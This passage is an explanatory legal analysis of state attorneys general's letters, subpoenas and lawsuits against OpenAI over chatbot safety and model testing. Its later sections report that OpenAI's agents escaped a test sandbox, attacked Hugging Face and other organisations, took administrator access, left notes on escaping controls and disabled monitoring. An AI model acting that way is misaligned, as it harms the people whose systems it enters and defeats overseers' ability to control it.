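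The companies had until 16 January 2026 to confirm that they would adopt the safeguards. The attorneys general asked them to reply by email and include dates for a meeting. Neither the 13 companies nor the states appear to have published any replies, so outsiders can't tell which companies agreed to which safeguards. The secrecy also makes any commitments harder to enforce. If a company broke a public promise to adopt a safeguard, a state could sue it for deceiving consumers, but a promise made only in a private email to the state's lawyers would not have deceived any consumers.

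### The letter about OpenAI's tests

On 3 August 2026, a smaller coalition of 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI alone (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed 13 days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The letter, addressed to Sam Altman, demanded that the company preserve evidence and asked it to stop certain tests.

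The attorneys general listed 11 categories of material to keep, including records of the attack and how OpenAI discovered it, earlier intrusions by its models, and staff complaints about testing. One category was based on news reports that an agent had left notes explaining how future versions of itself could escape OpenAI's controls. The letter warned that losing such material could lead to spoliation sanctions.

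This warning mattered in practice because AI tests produce many records. The attorneys general cited a report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that its employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A company might routinely delete these records to save space, but after 3 August OpenAI would have found it hard to explain a deletion as routine.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. Only a judge could order OpenAI to stop, but the attorneys general were setting out an argument they might later make in court. They called the tests an imminent risk of serious harm and warned that OpenAI's inability to control its products might put the public at risk of "irreparable harm", which is close to what a state must usually show to get an injunction before trial.

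A long pause in testing could also have left both OpenAI and its regulators knowing less about how dangerous a model is, since developers test hacking ability partly to learn this before release. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request was narrower than news coverage had suggested. It covered one type of test, and only until OpenAI could show that it ran such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". However, the attorneys general did not explain what would satisfy them.

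They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities. Employees can tell a state which documents exist and whom to question, even before it issues a subpoena.

### How an investigative subpoena works

An attorney general doesn't need a judge's permission to issue an investigative subpoena. In Alabama, for example, the attorney general's chief counsel signed the subpoena to OpenAI. Depending on the state, a subpoena can require written answers as well as documents and testimony.

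A company that objects to a subpoena usually negotiates first. Its lawyers may offer to search fewer employees' files, cover a shorter period or deliver the documents in stages. If the two sides can't agree, the company can ask a court in most states to narrow the subpoena or set it aside. It can argue that the demand is too broad, too expensive to meet or unrelated to any law the attorney general enforces. It can also withhold legally privileged communications with its lawyers. An out-of-state company may dispute whether the state's courts have power over it, although this is a weak argument if the investigation concerns a product it sells to the state's residents.

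The attorney general generally can't directly punish a company for refusing to comply with a subpoena. The office has to ask a judge to order the company to comply, and the judge can then punish disobedience as contempt of court. A company therefore risks little at first by answering slowly or partially, especially if it can claim to be cooperating.

Confidentiality rules differ by state, but many states restrict what the office can publish from a company's files while letting it share them with other attorneys general and use them in court. Offices also tend to say little while they investigate. When CalMatters (2025) asked whether OpenAI had answered the December 2024 letter about its charitable assets, Bonta's office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

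### Three subpoenas to OpenAI

New York's attorney general issued the broadest known subpoena to OpenAI on 12 June 2026, on behalf of a coalition. The text is not public, but The Wall Street Journal saw it. According to Lyn's (2026) summary of the newspaper's report, the coalition wanted documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of consumer and health data, its activities related to minors and older people, and sycophancy. The states had already raised several of these subjects in the December letter, which asked companies to change their products. They were now demanding records of how OpenAI made its decisions.

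Lyn counts 42 attorneys general in the coalition, the same number as in December. Condon (2026) mentions only "several states" in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Condon's agency, the Associated Press, emailed a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no answers by publication. OpenAI promised to respond constructively and cited its age prediction and parental controls. The subpoena arrived days after the company confidentially filed for its share offering, when an open investigation by many states could worry investors.

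Alabama's subpoena of 20 August concerns how OpenAI tests its models rather than how ChatGPT treats users. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, the full text of the subpoena, contains 16 requests, at least six of which closely follow the wording of the August letter. OpenAI must answer some in writing, naming everyone involved in the attack or the tests that led to it, listing every system the models used, and describing its safety measures in detail. It must also produce documents on any other unauthorized intrusion by its models, with no limit on how far back the search goes.

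Alabama also wants the names of all employees who have raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Investigators could use the list to decide whom to interview, but OpenAI would have to compile a record of its internal critics, some of whom may have expected their complaints to stay confidential. Employees on the list might need the whistleblower protection demanded in the August letter, which Alabama signed.

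The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the OpenAI Foundation, its board members and all its affiliates. Alabama has no role in supervising OpenAI's charity, but under this definition it could obtain records of what the Safety and Security Committee knew about the tests. A consumer protection subpoena can therefore reach some of the same evidence as charitable supervision, although it gives Alabama no say over how the directors pursue the mission.

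OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond. Whoever compiled the response had to list any privileged documents separately and swear that the search was complete and that OpenAI had withheld nothing else. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to identify who destroyed it, when and why. These instructions make a selective answer risky because someone has to vouch for it personally.

The best objection to Alabama's subpoena is its weak connection to Alabama. The Next Web notes that none of the requests mentions the state's consumers or anything OpenAI did there. The request about harm covers "any person" anywhere. OpenAI could also argue that an internal test that went wrong is not a deceptive trade practice. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) says the subpoena is meant to determine whether OpenAI's failure to ensure safety violated the state's consumer protection laws. Alabama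 could connect the test to these laws by comparing OpenAI's public assurances about testing with its internal records. It needs the subpoena only for the records.

OpenAI replied publicly that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give authorities a technical report. There appears to be no public record of whether it met Alabama's deadline or contested the subpoena.

California's subpoena falls between the other two in breadth. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. He served the subpoena on 30 September and made it public the next day (Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). He described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, so it covers more than the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not the effects of ChatGPT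 on its users.

| | Multistate, through New York | Alabama | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Main subject | Business practices and effects on users | Safety of model testing | Cybersecurity incidents and risks |
| Legal basis | Not reported | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Not named in the announcement |
| Text | Unpublished | Published in full | Unpublished |
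| Deadline | Not reported | 14 September 2026 | Not reported |
| OpenAI's public reply | It would engage constructively | It would share a technical report | It looked forward to providing information |

### The dispute over OpenAI's answers to California

OpenAI at first welcomed California's questions. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

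Less than seven weeks later, Bonta sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the scale of the problem therefore remained unclear and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

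Pusateri answered that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. His statement is compatible with Bonta's allegation, because a company can publish such reports and still withhold the internal records that a subpoena demands.

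Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because neither the subpoenas nor OpenAI's answers are public. Seven weeks is a short time to search a large company's files, and big investigations often take months. But if Bonta is right that OpenAI refused to provide details, more time alone would not have solved the problem. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had evidently told the state something important, though a total is much less useful than a record of each incident.

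Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but there is no public sign that he did so before he filed suit. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the records, since both sides must exchange relevant evidence under a judge's supervision. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents was no longer confidential once Bonta used it in his complaint.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida has gone beyond civil subpoenas. In April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI after the release of records from a ChatGPT account linked to Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University a year earlier. In the hours before the shooting, someone using the account asked when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually took to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI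 investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

On 21 April, Uthmeier added a criminal investigation by his department's Office of Statewide Prosecution. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The civil investigation continued and led to the state's lawsuit in June.

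The prosecutors are relying on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm, records of how it cooperates with police, and information about its organization, according to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that Uthmeier is considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable.

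These demands resemble those in a civil subpoena, but criminal prosecutors have stronger tools. If they have enough evidence of a crime, they can ask a judge for a search warrant, which lets investigators take records without waiting for the company to select them. Prosecutors can also present evidence to a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring charges. A conviction could mean prison for an individual or a fine for a company.

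Criminal cases are also harder to win because the state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil claims require only that its account is more likely true than not. Employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, although a corporation cannot withhold its own records on that ground. Running both investigations at once could make Florida's civil case harder, because witnesses who might otherwise testify may stay silent.

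The biggest obstacle to a criminal case is proving intent. To convict someone of aiding a crime in Florida, prosecutors normally have to prove that the person meant the crime to happen. A chatbot can't be a defendant, so they would need evidence that OpenAI or someone who worked there had that intent. OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, after it happened, then found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police. If no one at the company knew of the plan beforehand, a charge of aiding murder would be very hard to prove, even if ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker. A civil claim that OpenAI sold an unsafe product or misled consumers does not require proof that anyone there wanted a shooting.

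In September, Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). This suggests that he sees a gap in existing law. Later that month, Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) still described the criminal investigation as an examination of possible charges. No public record shows that Florida has charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

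## Lawsuits over what companies said about chatbot safety

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and treated them unfairly. Eight more states brought similar suits on 14 October, and Texas had followed by 27 October, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). All ten states rely mainly on general laws about honest business. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, supports this approach in its post *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, arguing that no law exempts AI.

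### Deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices

A deception claim has three elements. The company must have made a statement or failed to disclose something it should have. The statement or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It must also be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's choice. Florida's courts phrase this last element slightly differently, asking whether the deception works to the consumer's detriment.

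Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot won't give teenagers advice on extreme diets, and a mother lets her son use it for that reason. If the chatbot's filter doesn't work, the advertisement is false, a sensible parent would have believed it, and it affected her decision. The state doesn't have to prove that her son was harmed. It also doesn't have to find a parent who believed the advertisement, because the test is whether the advertisement was likely to mislead.

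A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. The Florida Attorney General relies on two tests from the state's courts. Under the older one, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. Under the newer one, courts consider whether the injury is substantial, whether the practice's benefits outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. A company that openly admitted its chatbot gave diet advice to 12-year-olds would not be deceiving anyone, but a state could still call the product unfair.

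Unconscionability comes from contract law. Florida has to show both that users had no meaningful choice and that the terms were unreasonably favorable to OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and that children cannot bargain over them. This looks like the weakest of the three claims. Most online services offer terms that way, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot. To show that the terms were unreasonably favorable, Florida points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms.

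### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued Altman and five OpenAI entities: the OpenAI Foundation, the PBC, and three subsidiaries that own the technology or run ChatGPT. The state included the Foundation because it sets OpenAI's safety mission and, according to the state, publishes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. A charity that controls a company can therefore face a consumer protection claim even in a state that has no power to supervise it as a charity.

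| Count | Claim | What Florida must show about harm |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | A substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid |
| II | Unconscionable practices | No meaningful choice, and one-sided terms |
| III | Deceptive practices | Statements or omissions likely to mislead consumers to their detriment |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | Collection that broke federal privacy rules |
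| V–VI | Negligence and gross negligence | Carelessness that caused injury |
| VII–VIII | Product liability for defective design and failure to warn | A defect or missing warning that caused injury |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement that consumers relied on and that led to harm |
| X | Public nuisance | Harm to public health or safety |

The first four counts are under the consumer protection statute. The others are common law claims, though the last also relies partly on nuisance statutes. Every count names Altman except the ninth, which is against OpenAI alone.

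### Matching statements to evidence

To prove deception, Florida has to pair what OpenAI told the public with facts that contradict it. The main pairs are as follows.

| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida cites against it |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised a safety research team 20 percent of its computing power, allegedly gave it 1 to 2 percent, and later dissolved it |
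| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version allegedly had no age check, parental controls worked only if a family linked its accounts, and researchers posing as teenagers got dangerous advice |
| Its Preparedness Framework required extensive testing of high-risk models | OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before Google's competing model |
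| ChatGPT can help people manage their health, finances and family businesses | In one study, people using chatbots misdiagnosed medical conditions as often as people without them |

The superalignment team, in the first row, studied how to prevent a highly capable AI from turning against people. When its head, Jan Leike, left, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later described the testing of GPT-4o as "squeezed".

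The second pair is the closest match, because "by default" describes how the product works when nobody changes its settings. A court could settle much of the dispute by establishing what happened when a 14-year-old opened ChatGPT on a given date. The answer may not entirely favor Florida. OpenAI said in June that it was already using software to predict users' ages, which is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that free users faced no gatekeeping whatsoever. The answer depends largely on when OpenAI began using the software and how many teenagers it missed.

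The other pairs match less closely. The one-week test involved a model OpenAI launched in 2024, so it doesn't directly disprove a statement about teenagers that was still on OpenAI's LinkedIn page in June 2026. But it could be evidence that OpenAI knew its testing fell short of its own published standard.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of deception by omission. In a 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could give advice on committing crimes if a user phrased the request in certain ways. Florida argues that OpenAI therefore knew of the danger for years but left it out of its advertising. The state makes the same argument about ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but, according to the state, don't mention that ChatGPT can invent information.

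The allegations in Florida's complaint are unproven. The state's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief". Much of the complaint's account of OpenAI's internal affairs comes from journalism, especially an April 2026 *New Yorker* article based on more than 100 interviews. Such sourcing is enough to start a lawsuit, but at trial Florida would need witnesses who saw the events or internal documents that record them.

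### The claim against Sam Altman

A chief executive is not automatically liable for everything a company does, so Florida alleges that Altman took part himself. It says he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Proving the second allegation would connect him directly to the claim that OpenAI skimped on testing while presenting the product as safe.

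Much of the other material about Altman is less useful. Florida recounts his 2023 dismissal and reinstatement, complaints from employees at an earlier company, and a former director's testimony that he created a "culture of lying". Even if all of this is true, misleading a board of directors is different from misleading consumers in Florida. American courts also generally don't let a party use evidence of someone's bad character to prove that they did a particular thing.

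A more relevant episode from the same period came in December 2022, when Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. That would be evidence that Altman knew of gaps in OpenAI's safety reviews, which bears on whether any violation was willful.

Altman may also argue that Florida's courts have no power over him because he lives in California. His lawyers reserved this defense in a footnote to every filing in federal court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida says he directed and approved conduct that reached its residents. If a judge sided with Altman, the claims against the companies could still continue.

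### Federal privacy rules in a state case

Count IV is based on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Under Florida's statute, breaking any law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates the statute itself, and the state argues that COPPA is such a law. COPPA requires an online service to tell parents what it collects from children under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent first, and to let parents review the information. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI does none of this. The state also alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as someone types a message, even without an account.

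COPPA poses a difficulty for Florida because it covers only services that are directed to children or whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over. Florida infers actual knowledge from widespread reporting about young users and from how easily a child can enter a false date of birth. But OpenAI could know that some children lie about their age without knowing that a particular user is a child. Its age-prediction software could help Florida, because OpenAI may learn from it that some users are under 13.

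The first major dispute in the case arose from Florida's express decision not to sue under COPPA itself. On 2 July, OpenAI moved the lawsuit from Highlands County to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. OpenAI argued that Count IV was really a federal claim, that applying COPPA to AI raised a new question of federal law, and that states could enforce COPPA only in federal court. Florida replied that the alleged COPPA violations were only one of several theories under its own statute, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

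Federal judges had already sent similar state lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and Discord back to state court. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's own brief cited these three cases. OpenAI did so only to argue that it should not have to pay Florida's legal fees. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that the federal court had sent Florida's case back as well.

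The ruling decided which court would hear the case, not whether OpenAI had deceived anyone. As a result, the jury Florida has requested will consist of local residents in a state courthouse. Other attorneys general can cite the ruling if OpenAI tries to move their cases, although it does not bind federal judges elsewhere.

### The eight suits of 14 October

One month later, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Kris Mayes of Arizona is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans. Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

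In all the suits, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate friendship, that this design reinforces delusions and encourages self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI hid the danger. They also say OpenAI led people to believe that it tested ChatGPT adequately while it was cutting back on safety for profit, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The Free Press Journal reports that the states also claim a public nuisance.

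Some of the wording is nearly the same too. The Florida and Iowa complaints and the Texas announcement all describe ChatGPT as a tool that feigns or fakes human compassion to collect minors' data "with no parental oversight". Mayes and Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, use almost the same sentence about OpenAI passing itself off as "a responsible actor". The states evidently shared drafts or copied from one another. This saves work, but if one judge finds a shared allegation too vague, OpenAI can show that ruling to the other judges.

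The differences are mostly in emphasis and in the statutes each state can use.

| State | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Alleges that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's sycophantic design, and cites its age rating in Apple's App Store |
| Arkansas | Also seeks limits on advanced testing and self-improving models |
| Idaho | Argues that false assurances of safety increased ChatGPT's users, data and revenue |
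| Iowa | Emphasizes dangerous medical advice, paranoia and coaching on suicide |
| Kansas | Describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked other companies |
| Montana | Cites warnings by OpenAI and Altman that AI could cause human extinction |
| Nebraska | Adds a claim under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
| West Virginia | Names eight OpenAI companies as defendants |

Arizona makes one of the most specific claims. It says in its complaint that ChatGPT's 13+ rating in the App Store indicates to parents that profanity, drug references, sexual content and violence are infrequent, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Parents are likely to see the rating just as they decide whether to allow the download, and someone can check whether such content is infrequent. But Arizona would need evidence of how often ordinary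 teenagers encounter it, which tests where researchers try to provoke bad answers don't measure.

In a filing quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho Attorney General Labrador says misplaced trust led people to use ChatGPT more, which brought OpenAI personal data, subscription fees and advertising partners. This argument could support disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made by unlawful conduct. It also lets Idaho claim a harm that doesn't depend on anyone's suicide, since a customer who pays for a safer product than the one they receive is harmed too.

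Nebraska's extra statute, which covers how online services must be designed for minors, can apply to the product itself, so the state may not need to identify a false statement for that claim. Its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, says ChatGPT is not appropriate for children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal.

All eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes a request about self-improving models to Arkansas alone, while The Free Press Journal attributes it to the states generally.

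The states' allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, as Arab News notes. If so, OpenAI could still face penalties for what it did earlier, but an injunction would be harder to justify. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer. They have some support from Common Sense Media, which reported in early October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe version.

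### Is "core to our mission" a factual claim?

OpenAI will probably argue that its broadest safety statements are too vague to deceive anyone. Courts generally don't penalize puffery, which is praise so general that no sensible buyer would treat it as a fact. The statement about OpenAI's mission is a good candidate because nobody can measure whether something is "core". In the same sentence, OpenAI defines safety as enabling AI's benefits "by mitigating the negative ones", meaning its negative effects, so it can say it promised only to reduce dangers, not to remove them all.

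Florida's best reply is that the sentence implies something about how OpenAI spends its money and time. A judge might find that implication false if OpenAI gave its main long-term safety team a tenth or less of the computing power it had promised. But Florida would then have trouble showing that the implication was material, because few parents choose a chatbot based on a research team's computing budget, and many have never heard of the team.

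In most of the cases, the statements that a state can most easily disprove, such as a percentage or a testing schedule, tend to appear in documents that consumers don't read, while the statements consumers do see tend to be vague. Florida's other main example, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", falls between the two. Parents care about it, and part of it describes a setting, but "helps keep" is weaker than a promise that teenagers will be safe. The post that Florida cites was on LinkedIn, a network for professionals, so the state will want evidence that parents saw it or something similar.

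Claims about omissions avoid some of this difficulty. A state alleging an omission must show that OpenAI knew about a serious danger that a parent would have wanted to know about, but it doesn't have to disprove a specific statement. The allegation of "failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers" may therefore matter more to Florida's deception count than any slogan.

### Did OpenAI warn people?

OpenAI can answer the omission claims by pointing to its disclosures, including its age limit and its rule that users under 18 need a parent or guardian's permission, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026). It can also cite the teen version's safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams acknowledged that "no system can be perfect".

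A warning helps a company only if the people at risk are likely to see it and it covers the danger in question. The 2023 technical report stated publicly that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes, so it both disclosed the risk, as OpenAI can argue, and showed that OpenAI knew about it, as Florida can argue. But parents don't usually read technical reports, so it probably helps Florida more. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would have a similar limit, because a user might take it as advice to double-check a date or a recipe, not as a warning that a long conversation could strengthen a delusion.

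The terms of service also do little to inform parents who never see them. According to Florida, people can use ChatGPT without an account, before they or their parents have seen or agreed to any terms, including the rule that children need a parent's permission.

OpenAI's safeguards could matter more under the unfairness test, which depends on whether consumers could have avoided the injury and whether the benefits outweigh it. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by KSAT, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures support its claim that most young users benefit, but they provide little evidence about the rare heavy user at the center of the states' cases.

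### Did something else cause the harm?

OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that ChatGPT did not cause the death at issue. It can also point to a user's earlier illness, a violent person's own decision, or other people's failure to help. These arguments could be powerful because research on extended chatbot use has not established how often chatbots make people worse.

What Florida has to prove about harm depends on the count. For negligence and product liability, it has to prove that ChatGPT was a legal cause of real injuries. A murderer's decision to kill can break the chain of causation, but it may not if OpenAI should have foreseen that someone would use ChatGPT that way. The states answer this defense by saying the dangers were foreseeable. For unfairness, Florida has to show a substantial injury, but that could be the loss of children's privacy instead of a death.

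Causation matters least for deception claims, since a state could obtain a penalty even if no child was harmed. The ten states' accounts of shootings and suicides may therefore be partly unnecessary to their strongest claim. The accounts show why a statement about safety would matter to a parent, and they may influence a jury. But OpenAI can respond to each one by arguing about what else was wrong in that person's life.

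### How the penalties add up

Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. California's unfair competition law, which Attorney General Bonta is using in his separate suit over model testing, allows up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends much less on these amounts than on what counts as one violation, and Florida's complaint includes no method for counting violations.

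The table applies four methods to invented numbers, except for the user counts, which are based on Florida's allegation of tens of thousands of ChatGPT users under 13 and millions in all.

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | At $10,000 (Florida) | At $2,500 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 20 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Each harmful conversation | 1,000 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
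| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million | $50 million |
| Each user in the state | 2 million | $20 billion | $5 billion |

The same conduct could therefore cost OpenAI less than a lawyer's annual salary or most of a year's revenue, which West Virginia's complaint puts at more than $25 billion. Counting each statement makes sense if the wrong is publishing something false, or each user if every person who received the statement was wronged separately. Counting conversations fits the unfairness claims better, because those claims concern what ChatGPT did rather than what OpenAI said about it. For Count IV, the natural unit is each child whose data OpenAI collected without consent.

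These are maximums, and a judge can order less. The Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, so no court is likely to order $20 billion over a website slogan. Still, in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, and the penalty came to $375 million at the state's limit of $5,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware. The same number of violations would come to $750 million at Florida's limit and $187.5 million at California's. New Mexico also won a $567 million order to repair the public nuisance, so penalties may be the smaller part of what a company pays.

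The uncertainty gives OpenAI a reason to settle, particularly while it prepares to sell shares to the public. A settlement would spare both sides a ruling on how to count. Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state, according to KSAT.

### What Florida wants before trial

On 28 September, two weeks after news of the case's return to state court, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to restrict OpenAI before trial. He wants the company to stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and to warn users of its risks every time they log in, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and to prevent it from using first-person language, claiming to have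 feelings or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because Florida's consumer statute expressly allows injunctions when the state enforces it. If a judge agrees, Florida could get an injunction without proving that ChatGPT will seriously injure someone while the case is pending.

Only some of Florida's requests follow from deception. If OpenAI's advertising is false, the obvious remedy is to correct it or stop running it. To keep minors off ChatGPT altogether, Florida needs the broader argument that offering it to them is unfair even if OpenAI describes it honestly. The requested ban on first-person language rests on Florida's claim that a chatbot that calls itself "I" is misrepresenting itself as human. That claim is weak for most users, who know they are talking to software,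 but stronger for young children and people who already believe the chatbot is conscious.

Uthmeier's most ambitious request is that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). This request has little to do with advertising and concerns dangers to people who may never have used ChatGPT or seen anything OpenAI said about it.

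## Lawsuits over how AI models are tested

An AI model that escapes during testing can harm people who have never used its developer's products. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the attack, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a judge to change how OpenAI develops models, not just what it tells customers about them.

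### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment that should have no connection to the internet. The agents got online anyway and reached one of Hugging Face's live databases. California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, taking some 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

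OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented, a word Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also used in an August interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

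Other incidents came to light afterward. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases from the complaint involving the software repository RubyGems, a German website, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites. In another case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

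Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. On 25 September, it announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, and the pause lasted until 1 October. Later in the fall, it reported that agents working inside the company had disabled some of its monitoring.

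### More than 80 losses of control

According to NPR, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the number of published cases at 19 by mid-October, though the two figures may cover different kinds of events.

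Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described them as cyber incidents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed they were 80 separate cyberattacks. A case of lost control could be a serious break-in or an agent opening a web page it should have left alone. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Outsiders would need a record of each case to check OpenAI's claim, and Bonta alleges that the company refused to give him those details.

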